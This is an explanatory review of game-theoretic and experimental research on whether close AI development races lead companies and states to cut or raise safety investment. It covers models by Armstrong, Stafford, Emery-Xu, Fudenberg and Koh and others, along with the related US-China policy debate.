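# Do close AI races lead developers to cut or raise safety investment?

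## Why would a close race make developers cut safety?

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to be first with a powerful new AI system. A badly made system could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including its developer, and some leading developers openly accept this. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). But safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to get ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that prioritize speed.

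Theorists disagree about whether this pressure gets worse as rivals draw level. The older and better-known view is that it does, because a small cut in safety can decide a close race. The standard statement of this view is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The other view is that a developer that has fallen behind has more reason to gamble than one that is level with its rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which a race can be safer when developers are tied than when one is ahead.

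### Safety investment, closeness and stakes

"Safety investment" has several meanings in this literature, and a result about one does not necessarily hold for the others. Armstrong and colleagues define it as the level of precaution a developer takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), where more precaution slows the developer down. Stafford and colleagues treat it largely as a matter of timing. In each period of their model, each competing state either deploys the technology or waits until it understands the technology better.

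Economists often model the choice as a budget instead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a company's computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In Gan's racing model, the safety share stays fixed at 5%, and companies compete by moving computing power from customers to capability research. A company can therefore make the race more dangerous without cutting its safety budget.

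Whether competition cuts or raises safety investment can depend on what counts as safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies firms that build products on one supplier's model and pay for extra training against everyday errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice. Competition between those firms generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. This result is consistent with the fear that races cut safety, because Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. A firm whose chatbot gives bad legal advice bears the loss itself, while a catastrophe would also harm its rivals.

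A close race is one in which the gap in capability between the leader and the next developer is small. A race with many competitors or enormous stakes is not close if one developer is years ahead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom argues that a small lead leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a system needs six months of control work that can start only when the rest of it is finished. A leader who is two years ahead can stop to do this work and stay in front, but one who is two months ahead would lose first place, possibly to a less careful developer. A large lead also lets a developer accept, for a while, safety measures that make its system slower or weaker. Bostrom treats the number of rivals as an additional problem, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer willing to go ahead without safeguards and will find it harder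 to agree.

In these models, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, since neither friend would then leave alone. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. Two developers can both take hardly any precautions and regret it, even though neither could do better by being careful on its own.

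Enmity is how bad a developer considers a rival's safe win, compared with a disaster. It ranges from 0, where the developer doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that a value of 0.4 means a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster. A winner-take-all market creates high enmity even when a company's managers are friendly, because the company would be left with nothing if a rival won.

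### The model

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, each developer has a capability c, which is its ability to build the technology before it gives up any speed for safety. Each developer chooses a safety level s, and the one with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every competitor. A developer receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely (where e is enmity), and 0 if there is a disaster.

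Safety directly reduces a developer's score, and complete safety reduces it by 1. A gap of 0.1 is therefore a lead equal to a tenth of the reduction from complete safety.

Take two developers who know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap Δ. Say the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap by being less careful than the leader, which means a safety level just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its win is safe with probability s − Δ, so that is roughly its payoff. If it doesn't try, the leader wins, the win is safe with probability s, and the laggard receives s(1 − e) on average. The laggard is indifferent between the two when

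s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, the gap divided by the enmity. A higher level would let the laggard overtake, and a lower one would add needless risk, because the leader would win anyway. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader's safety level is 1.

The laggard's choice holds the leader there. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model and recovers a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e for the laggard. This works out to equal scores for the two, with the leader winning the tie, so any extra caution would make the leader lose the race. At e = 1 the laggard takes no precautions and still loses. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so the laggard's recklessness adds risk only through the safety the leader gives up to stay in front.

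Close races are dangerous in the model because, for a given enmity e, the leader's safety level falls in proportion to the gap once the gap is smaller than e. At the maximum enmity of 1, a gap of 0.1 gives the leader a safety level of 0.1, and so a disaster risk of 90%, while a gap of 0.5 lowers the risk to 50%. At an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2 and the risk is 80%, while a gap of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

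The number of developers does not appear in Δ/e, so a third or a tenth competitor changes nothing if the gap between the top two stays the same. On average, though, adding competitors narrows that gap. Armstrong and colleagues draw each developer's capability at random, uniformly between 0 and a maximum μ, which makes the average gap between the best two of n developers μ/(n + 1). For μ = 2, the average gap is 0.67 with two developers and 0.33 with five.

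### Why knowing more can make things worse

The maximum μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is large, developers differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins. If μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and in the only equilibrium, developers take no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three assumptions about what developers know. If no developer knows any capability, including its own, then cutting its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the developer would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), again with a ceiling of 1. If each developer knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), so weaker developers take more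 risk than stronger ones. If every capability is public, the leader chooses Δ/e as before.

Averaged over all the capabilities that developers might turn out to have, the paper's formulas give these disaster risks:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five developers, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
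| Two developers, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two developers, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, each piece of knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A developer that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell when cutting safety would help it win. It may be so far ahead that a cut only adds risk, or so far behind that a cut achieves nothing. Once it knows its own capability, it can gamble when it is weak. But the most capable developer still wins, so the winner is a risk-taker only if every developer is weak at once, which is rare when μ is large (the probability shrinks like 1/μⁿ). When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, however capable the two of them are. The probability of such a near-tie shrinks only like 1/μ. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect an information hazard, a harm that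 comes from learning something true.

The last row is the exception, because public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. With two developers and e = 0.5, a developer that knows only its own capability takes complete precautions when that capability is at least 1 + e, or 1.5, which is impossible if the maximum is 1. With public knowledge, a capability gap of 0.5 is enough, and a quarter of such races have a gap at least that large.

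The advice that ignorance is safest rests mostly on the first column, which fits the present least well. Armstrong and colleagues defended that column's assumption in 2013 by arguing that research groups knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be. A company that constantly tests its own models is in a different position. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, stress that what AI firms have in-house is often private and can differ from what they have released, which puts today's developers somewhere between the second and third columns. There the differences are modest, and their sign depends on enmity.

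### What the authors would do about it

Armstrong and colleagues draw three main suggestions from the model. Developers and governments could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or joining forces in one project. Developers could reduce their number by merging. Funders could steer research towards technologies with a high μ, where taking risks gains little. They also mention agreements to leave the equilibrium when a race looks especially dangerous. They are more hesitant about information, because the secrecy that helps in some of their cases also makes trust harder to build.

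However, merging developers makes the race riskier if each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because with fewer competitors it is more likely that all of them are weak. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two developers and a little over 1% with five.

Lowering enmity reduces risk in every case examined. In the third row of the table, where two developers know something about their capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 nearly halves the risk. But that result is an average, and small reductions in enmity do little in a very close race. Bova and colleagues study one way to lower enmity, a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because the winner keeps less. Suppose e = 1, the pledge is half the prize, and developers value the donated half somewhat less than their own money (a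 rival's donation is 40% as bad as disaster in the units above). Effective enmity falls to 0.625. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.1 to 0.16, and disaster risk falls only from 90% to 84%. A pledge of nine-tenths would lower the risk to 36%. Bova and colleagues are more hopeful about clauses that developers join before anyone has taken the lead, which can in theory secure complete safety and leave every developer better off.

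### How much rests on the assumptions

The model's extreme numbers depend a lot on the rule that the top score wins for certain, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a "strong assumption". In an exact tie, the formula Δ/e gives a safety level of 0 for any enmity above zero, even 0.01. Two developers who barely mind losing to each other would therefore make disaster certain, when complete safety on both sides would give each a payoff of at least 0.99. They do this for the same reason that two shops with identical goods undercut each other down to cost. Whatever level of safety they share, either can win outright by going slightly lower. In a real research project, skipping a month of testing improves a developer's chances by some uncertain amount but doesn't guarantee a win. If a small cut in safety brings only a small gain, developers have less temptation to make it.

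Assuming an enmity of 1 is just as demanding. It means that a developer considers a catastrophe that also destroys it no worse than a rival's safe success. A laggard with that view has nothing to lose, so it will take any chance of a safe win, however slim. If disaster is instead ten times as bad for a developer as losing, its enmity is 0.1, and a gap of 0.1 produces no risk, rather than the 90% risk it produces when enmity is 1. Roussel and colleagues allow for this in their own model by letting the cost of catastrophe exceed the whole value of winning. The result depends at least as much on what a developer's leaders believe about that cost as on the gap.

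In the reading-group post *Superintelligence 28*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage raises a different doubt about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describes the same kind of model in less depth. He questions whether safety and capability conflict. Customers may reward careful companies, and a system that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. Tsoy's results support this for everyday errors. The objection is weaker for precautions that work by delaying release, such as holding a finished system back for six months of tests. In Bostrom's account, a close race threatens these precautions most.

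Finally, all the developers in the model choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh class it among static games with "once-and-for-all decisions". Armstrong and colleagues describe a gradual decline, in which each developer reduces its safety a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium, but the mathematics contains only the end point. A developer in the model therefore cannot find out whether its rival is cutting corners before it chooses, or pause when tests turn up something alarming and resume once it understands the problem.

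## When can a close race make developers more careful?

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues imagine two states that want a technology for its military or political advantage. Unlike the developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model, these states can wait, but one that waits risks losing to a rival that doesn't. The paper, dated November 2022, is still a preliminary draft with no journal version.

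### Waiting, deploying and gambling

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In every period it can wait, deploy the strongest version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 has no weaker version. Deployment may win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly, and after a harmless failure the race goes on. If both states deploy at once, the one with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win, and a coin toss decides who goes first if the versions are equal. Each state then has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of disaster or failure.

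The winner receives 0 and the loser −e, where e is enmity, but both receive −1 if there is a disaster. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity means the same thing in both models. Here e is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Deploying AI is more dangerous when a state uses the strongest version it can build. In one of the paper's examples, a state below level 3 that does this runs an 11% risk of disaster, compared with 1% if it deploys a version one level below its limit. A laggard at level 1 must therefore accept an 11% risk to deploy at all, but once it catches up to level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful system at a 1% risk.

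A laggard might accept the 11% risk of disaster because the leader is deploying too, at much lower risk, and a laggard that waits will almost certainly lose. Waiting is therefore worth about −e, where e is enmity. Call p the chance that an attempt with the laggard's weaker technology ends the race, whether by a win or by a disaster. The model's other assumptions keep p between 11% and 15% in the example, so the laggard's chance of winning on any one attempt is at most 4%. An attempt removes the prospect of losing to the leader with probability p, which saves the laggard e × p on average, but the risk of disaster brings an expected loss of 0.11. The gamble is worth taking roughly when e × p is greater than 0.11. If p is 14%, enmity has to be about 0.8 or more.

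Two states that are level at 2 face a much easier choice. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, which gives it an expected payoff of −e/2. The risk of disaster from deploying the weaker version lowers its expected payoff by only 0.01. If e × p is no more than 0.02, both wait until one of them has mastered the technology. Otherwise, both deploy the weaker version. Either could instead deploy its strongest version and get the first chance to win. But if p is 14%, that would raise its chance of winning on an attempt only from 13% to 14%, while raising the risk of disaster from 1% to 11%.

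With p at 14% and enmity at 0.9, the model's rules give a disaster risk over the whole race of about 41% when one state is a level behind and about 7% when both are at level 2.

### What the result claims

The paper's Proposition 2 generalises the example. It compares a tie, with both states at level 2, with a gap, where the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The answer depends on e × p:

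| Enmity × chance that an attempt ends the race (e × p) | What the states do | Which is riskier? |
|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 0.02 in the example) | Nobody deploys before mastering the technology | Neither, since the risk is zero in both |
| Middling | The laggard waits, and tied states deploy the weaker version | The tie |
| High (above roughly 0.11 in the example) | The laggard gambles, and tied states deploy the weaker version | The gap |

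So a tie is safer than a gap only if enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a decent chance of success. In the middle row, catching up makes the race more dangerous, though sometimes only slightly. If enmity in the example is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the disaster risk is about 7% with either a tie or a gap, and the tie is riskier by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases where cautious deployment carries a low risk, reckless deployment carries a moderate one, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough. Their numerical calculations suggest that the result holds more widely, and they find the same pattern with more than two competitors.

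A laggard with almost no chance of winning, even by cutting corners, gives up, and overall risk is then often at its lowest. As it catches up, it first becomes more reckless, then more careful. The paper compares a laggard in the reckless stage to a runner just close enough to the front to win by cheating.

These results don't cover safety budgets, because knowledge in the model grows at a fixed rate whatever the states do, which leaves them no safety research to cut. A "careful" state is one that holds back from deploying what it barely understands. Some versions of the race have several equilibria, because each state will hold back only if it expects the other to. The paper always assumes the states reach the one with the lowest disaster risk, but two tied states that distrust each other could end up in a riskier one.

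### Risk compensation

In the same model, safety research can raise the overall risk of disaster through risk compensation. This means taking bolder actions because each action has become safer, as a driver might speed up after fitting better brakes. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is only 0.3 and the race starts with one state ahead. If the strongest version of the technology carries a disaster risk above 20%, both states wait, and they deploy a weaker version only if the laggard catches up. If that risk is below 17%, they always deploy the strongest version they can. Research that cuts the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% therefore raises the risk over the whole race from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements bring the overall risk down again.

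In Stafford and colleagues' model, a partial safety advance can increase the risk. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such an advance until it is good enough to make a large difference. The problem is less of a worry when enmity between states is high, because states are then more likely to be using their most dangerous technology already. Lower enmity never increases the risk in the model.

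### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this general kind. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, both players chose between a Safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an Unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units.

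The risk of a setback that would wipe out a player's earnings rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

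The findings about falling behind come from exploratory analysis that the researchers did afterwards. The clearest pattern was imitation. If a player's rival had just made an Unsafe move, the odds that the player would make one next were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607). The evidence that position mattered was weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an Unsafe move (−0.296, p = 0.048), but this effect was not statistically significant without a control for the player's first move (p = 0.113). It also depended on what the player had just done. After a player had played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

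This is weak support for the idea of a dangerous laggard. In the experiment, reckless players put only themselves at risk, so a leader had no reason to hurry to stop the laggard from causing a disaster. That may not matter much in theory, since Stafford and colleagues find that their two main results still hold when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it. A bigger problem is that only players who won or tied could suffer setbacks. A player who stayed behind risked no setback by playing Unsafe, whereas the laggard in the model risks a disaster every time it gambles. Imitation also fits the older fear of a race to the bottom at least as well as the laggard story.

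*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with language models as players. The models differed in how they responded to rivals and to their position in the race. Some could recite the rules without keeping track of the game, so their choices are little evidence of how human developers would behave.

### Would a larger American lead buy time for safety?

The two theories matter most in the debate about the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that a large American lead is the main hope for safety. Like Bostrom, Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month one. The longer lead would let a country "cash in" some of it by pausing, or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. Aschenbrenner doesn't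 expect a treaty to solve the problem, because in a tight race each side would fear that the other was about to break it. A country with a secure lead could instead set safety rules for everyone else, as the United States did with nuclear technology.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) favors a US lead of 12 to 24 months, which the company thinks could be secured with measures such as tighter controls on chip exports. It expects that if Chinese developers catch up, companies in both countries will test models less before release and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. That would be consistent with trailing developers doing less safety work, but it could equally reflect different habits or rules in China. Anthropic also stands to gain from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors.

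US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was blunter in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). This is an argument against slowing down, and it doesn't imply that the United States would use a larger lead to be careful. Bessent came closer to the safety argument in May, when he attributed Beijing's interest in discussing guardrails to the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

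In those talks, the two governments agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a lead allows more time for safety only if whoever is ahead is willing to give up part of it, and President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

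Critics think that talk of a race helps to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that race rhetoric could undermine cooperation on responsible development. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has argued that the belief in a race will push every country to deploy systems it hasn't tested properly, and that this is a greater danger than one country falling behind. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar objection to *Situational Awareness*, saying that its story of national survival makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

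In the models' terms, these critics are saying that pursuing a lead raises enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, so a campaign that doubles both leaves the leader no safer than before. The objection is stronger the more rhetoric drives the rivalry, so it is weaker if China would compete just as hard whatever Americans said.

*The Real Stakes of the AI Race* raises another problem, that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would mean. Anthropic similarly concedes that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. Both models have a finish line, so they would be a poor guide to a rivalry that continues without one.

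Roussel and colleagues challenge the claim that slowing down must be against a country's interests. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race, and a state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the winner takes everything, the states are level and a small advantage matters a great deal, each state will pause if it expects the other to, provided that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A joint pause therefore requires each side to trust the other, and level rivals will race if catastrophe seems less bad than that. Roussel and colleagues argue that rising concern about AI makes a joint pause more realistic. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

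A wider gap has mixed effects on states' willingness to join such a pause. If one state is ahead by 0.2, a little more than the 0.15 advantage that comes from racing, the leader will join however bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. The laggard will join only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A larger American lead could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing, which counts against the view that a lead makes agreement easier.

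In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes the race safer until the leader takes complete precautions. Bessent put the American lead at three to six months in April 2026, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). Suppose that complete precautions would delay a developer by two years and that enmity is 1, roughly the level that "nothing else matters" implies. A six-month lead then gives a disaster risk of 75% and an 18-month lead gives 25%, which supports the case for a larger lead.

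In Stafford and colleagues' model, widening the gap between rivals doesn't always make a race safer, and it differs from the older model on this point when enmity is high. If China is now close enough to count as level, pushing it back to 18 months behind could turn a careful competitor into a desperate one. If it is already desperate, the same push might persuade it to give up, particularly if chip controls also left it with technology too weak to be worth gambling on. The model has three knowledge levels and doesn't measure gaps in months, so a government can't use it to work out how far behind a rival must be to give up rather than take dangerous risks.

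The authors warn against using their results to manipulate the gap between competitors. They accept that when the laggard is reckless, other countries might reduce the danger by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. But they think it may be more effective to build institutions that reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying an especially risky technology. *The IAEA Solution* models one such bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

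## Which assumptions decide what the models predict?

Armstrong and colleagues' model differs from Stafford and colleagues' in several ways, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters most. Other models vary the assumptions separately.

### How surely the better performer wins

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score wins for certain, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same payoffs for two states but let luck play a part. A state's chance of winning is

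1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

A developer's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and its lead is its performance minus its rival's. Decisiveness, m, measures how surely a small lead wins the race. At m = 0, each developer has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its lead. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50.

Take two developers with equal capability and the same safety level s. If one of them cuts its level by a small amount ε, it adds a disaster risk of ε in the half of cases where it wins, which costs it ε/2. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s, where e is enmity. The cost and the gain balance at

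s = 2/(m × e),

with a ceiling of 1. For an enmity of 0.9, this gives:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level in a tie | Disaster risk in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 | 96% |

At low decisiveness, even tied developers take complete precautions, because skipping some would hardly improve their chances. As decisiveness grows without limit, the smallest cut in precautions decides who wins a tie, and the safety level falls to 0. If capabilities are unequal, the leader's safety level approaches the capability gap divided by enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. That model also predicts certain disaster when developers with very low enmity are tied, but this changes if luck plays a small part in who wins. At an enmity of 0.01, tied developers then take complete precautions unless decisiveness is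 above 200.

Even with luck, close races are riskier than uneven ones. At a decisiveness of 6 and an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.5 lowers the disaster risk from 63% to about 46%. With that gap, the risk would be 44% if the top score always won. Luck therefore reduces risk mainly when developers are close. When the gap is wide, luck raises the risk slightly because the laggard takes fewer precautions and now wins more than a quarter of the time.

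Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining time to a bomb, and it spent far more to build one faster. But it had also entered the war by then, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from decisiveness and how much from enmity. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI.

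Decisiveness also affects whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range up to 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6. Luck weakens the temptation to cut safety most in near-ties, which are the main danger when capabilities are public, so that risk drops quickly as decisiveness falls. Luck does much less to deter the weak developers that gamble when capabilities are private. Openness can also add little risk when decisiveness is extremely high. If the top score is certain to win, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% in this example, whether capabilities are public or private.

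The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can backfire. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

In the models discussed so far, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case where the loser's precautions affect the risk, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests during the race. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, the safety level falls by up to 45%.

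### Whether developers can respond to each other

A developer that chooses its safety level once can't reward a rival for holding back. Fudenberg and Koh instead study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. The hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) then grows with the size of that gap. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

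For firms that start level with each other and with safety, the outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it would be to race from there:

| Effective hazard | Which equilibria exist |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

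Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race, each gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. When the hazard is below this lower limit, both prefer to race, and a promise to slow down wouldn't last. The upper limit applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down, it gives up the whole (1 − g)α because its rival keeps progressing, so it slows down only if the hazard is above this limit. Between the limits, both firms would generally be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

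In one of the paper's examples, the leader starts level with safety and its rival starts slightly behind. If the leader expects a race once the rival catches up, it races at once, because racing is worth 0.3448 relative to its initial rate of profit and slowing down in the meantime is worth 0.3396, a difference of only about 1.5%. If it expects both firms to pace after the rival catches up, it slows down.

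In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits for it unless safety has fallen too far behind. The laggard's racing adds no danger because the hazard depends only on the most capable system, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model a laggard can cause a disaster with its own inferior technology. Once the firms in the pacing equilibrium are level, they can pause together without either falling behind, and if one pulled ahead, the other would start racing again. A close race can therefore lead to safety, though not reliably, since level firms may race instead of pausing.

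The kind of safety progress matters too. Faster growth in safety knowledge makes pacing easier to sustain. But a discovery that only makes it less dangerous for capabilities to be a given distance ahead of safety can make racing attractive again, much like the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model.

Hidden internal models make pacing harder because a firm can race for a while before its rival notices. Suppose safety advances half as fast as a firm racing at full speed, and a firm's internal progress stays secret for six months. A firm that cheats from the start will be ahead by three months of full-speed work when its rival finds out. If the hazard is between the two limits and never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only if the delay before a rival finds out is short enough. If the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest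 that outside evaluators with access to internal research could shorten the delay.

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities can be dangerous in a race where each developer chooses only once, because a developer can use it only to work out how much safety to cut. If developers can keep responding to each other, they can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back.

The hope of mutual restraint depends on whether firms can reduce the shared danger by slowing down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race between two countries in which the first to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, gains lasting dominance. In this race, the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision about when to move, and the fear of being second drives a race to the bottom. This account is more plausible for two hostile governments than for two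 companies whose customers can switch to a better model next year.

### How many firms compete, and for what prize

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed, which raises the risk of disaster. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, each firm spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety because it has more rivals to outpace.

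Their model also predicts that reaching AGI is worth the danger to firms only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out loses its chance of winning and would still be hurt by a catastrophe.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of disaster when the market is below the critical size and raises it when the market is above. Firms with few rivals have room to spend on safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

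Gan also finds that more competitors mean more risk, although each company in that model brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. In Gan's main scenario, the disaster risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds nearly the reverse. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes the race less reckless. Polborn is also one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, so the two results probably reflect different model set-ups rather than a disagreement. A regulator deciding on a merger would need to know which set-up is closer to the real industry.

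The number of competitors can itself depend on the prize and the cost of entry. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team bears its research costs but only one wins. Only the strongest teams find it worthwhile to compete, so the field stays small. Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI and using government purchasing to encourage cooperation.

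Competition can also make firms more patient. The economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that firms may wait to learn from their rivals. This weakens the assumption that moving first is always an advantage.

### How long the race lasts and how behaviour spreads

In the models so far, developers work out their best choice. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues instead study populations in which teams copy whoever is doing well. In their 2020 paper *To Regulate or Not*, each team either follows safety precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves faster at the risk of a setback that wipes out its gains. In this model, the right policy depends on how long the race lasts.

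In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of a setback is below about 33%, teams skip precautions and are collectively better off, because the gain from faster innovation outweighs the setbacks. If the risk is above about 78%, careful behaviour spreads without regulation. Between those values, teams would do better if all were careful, but recklessness spreads because a reckless team beats a careful one to the prize. Regulation helps in this middle range. Below it, requiring precautions would only slow down useful work.

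In a long race, earnings along the way matter more, so the threat of a setback that destroys them makes developers more cautious. Some long races make developers too cautious, and society would gain from encouraging them to take more risk. That conclusion assumes faster innovation is a benefit, and it is much less persuasive when the possible disaster can't be reversed.

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment used the same difference in speed, and its two higher risk levels fall in the middle and high ranges. The theory would therefore suggest safer play at the highest risk level, but the experiment did not find this. It did find that participants imitated each other, which fits the idea that behaviour spreads, although in the theory teams copy successful teams.

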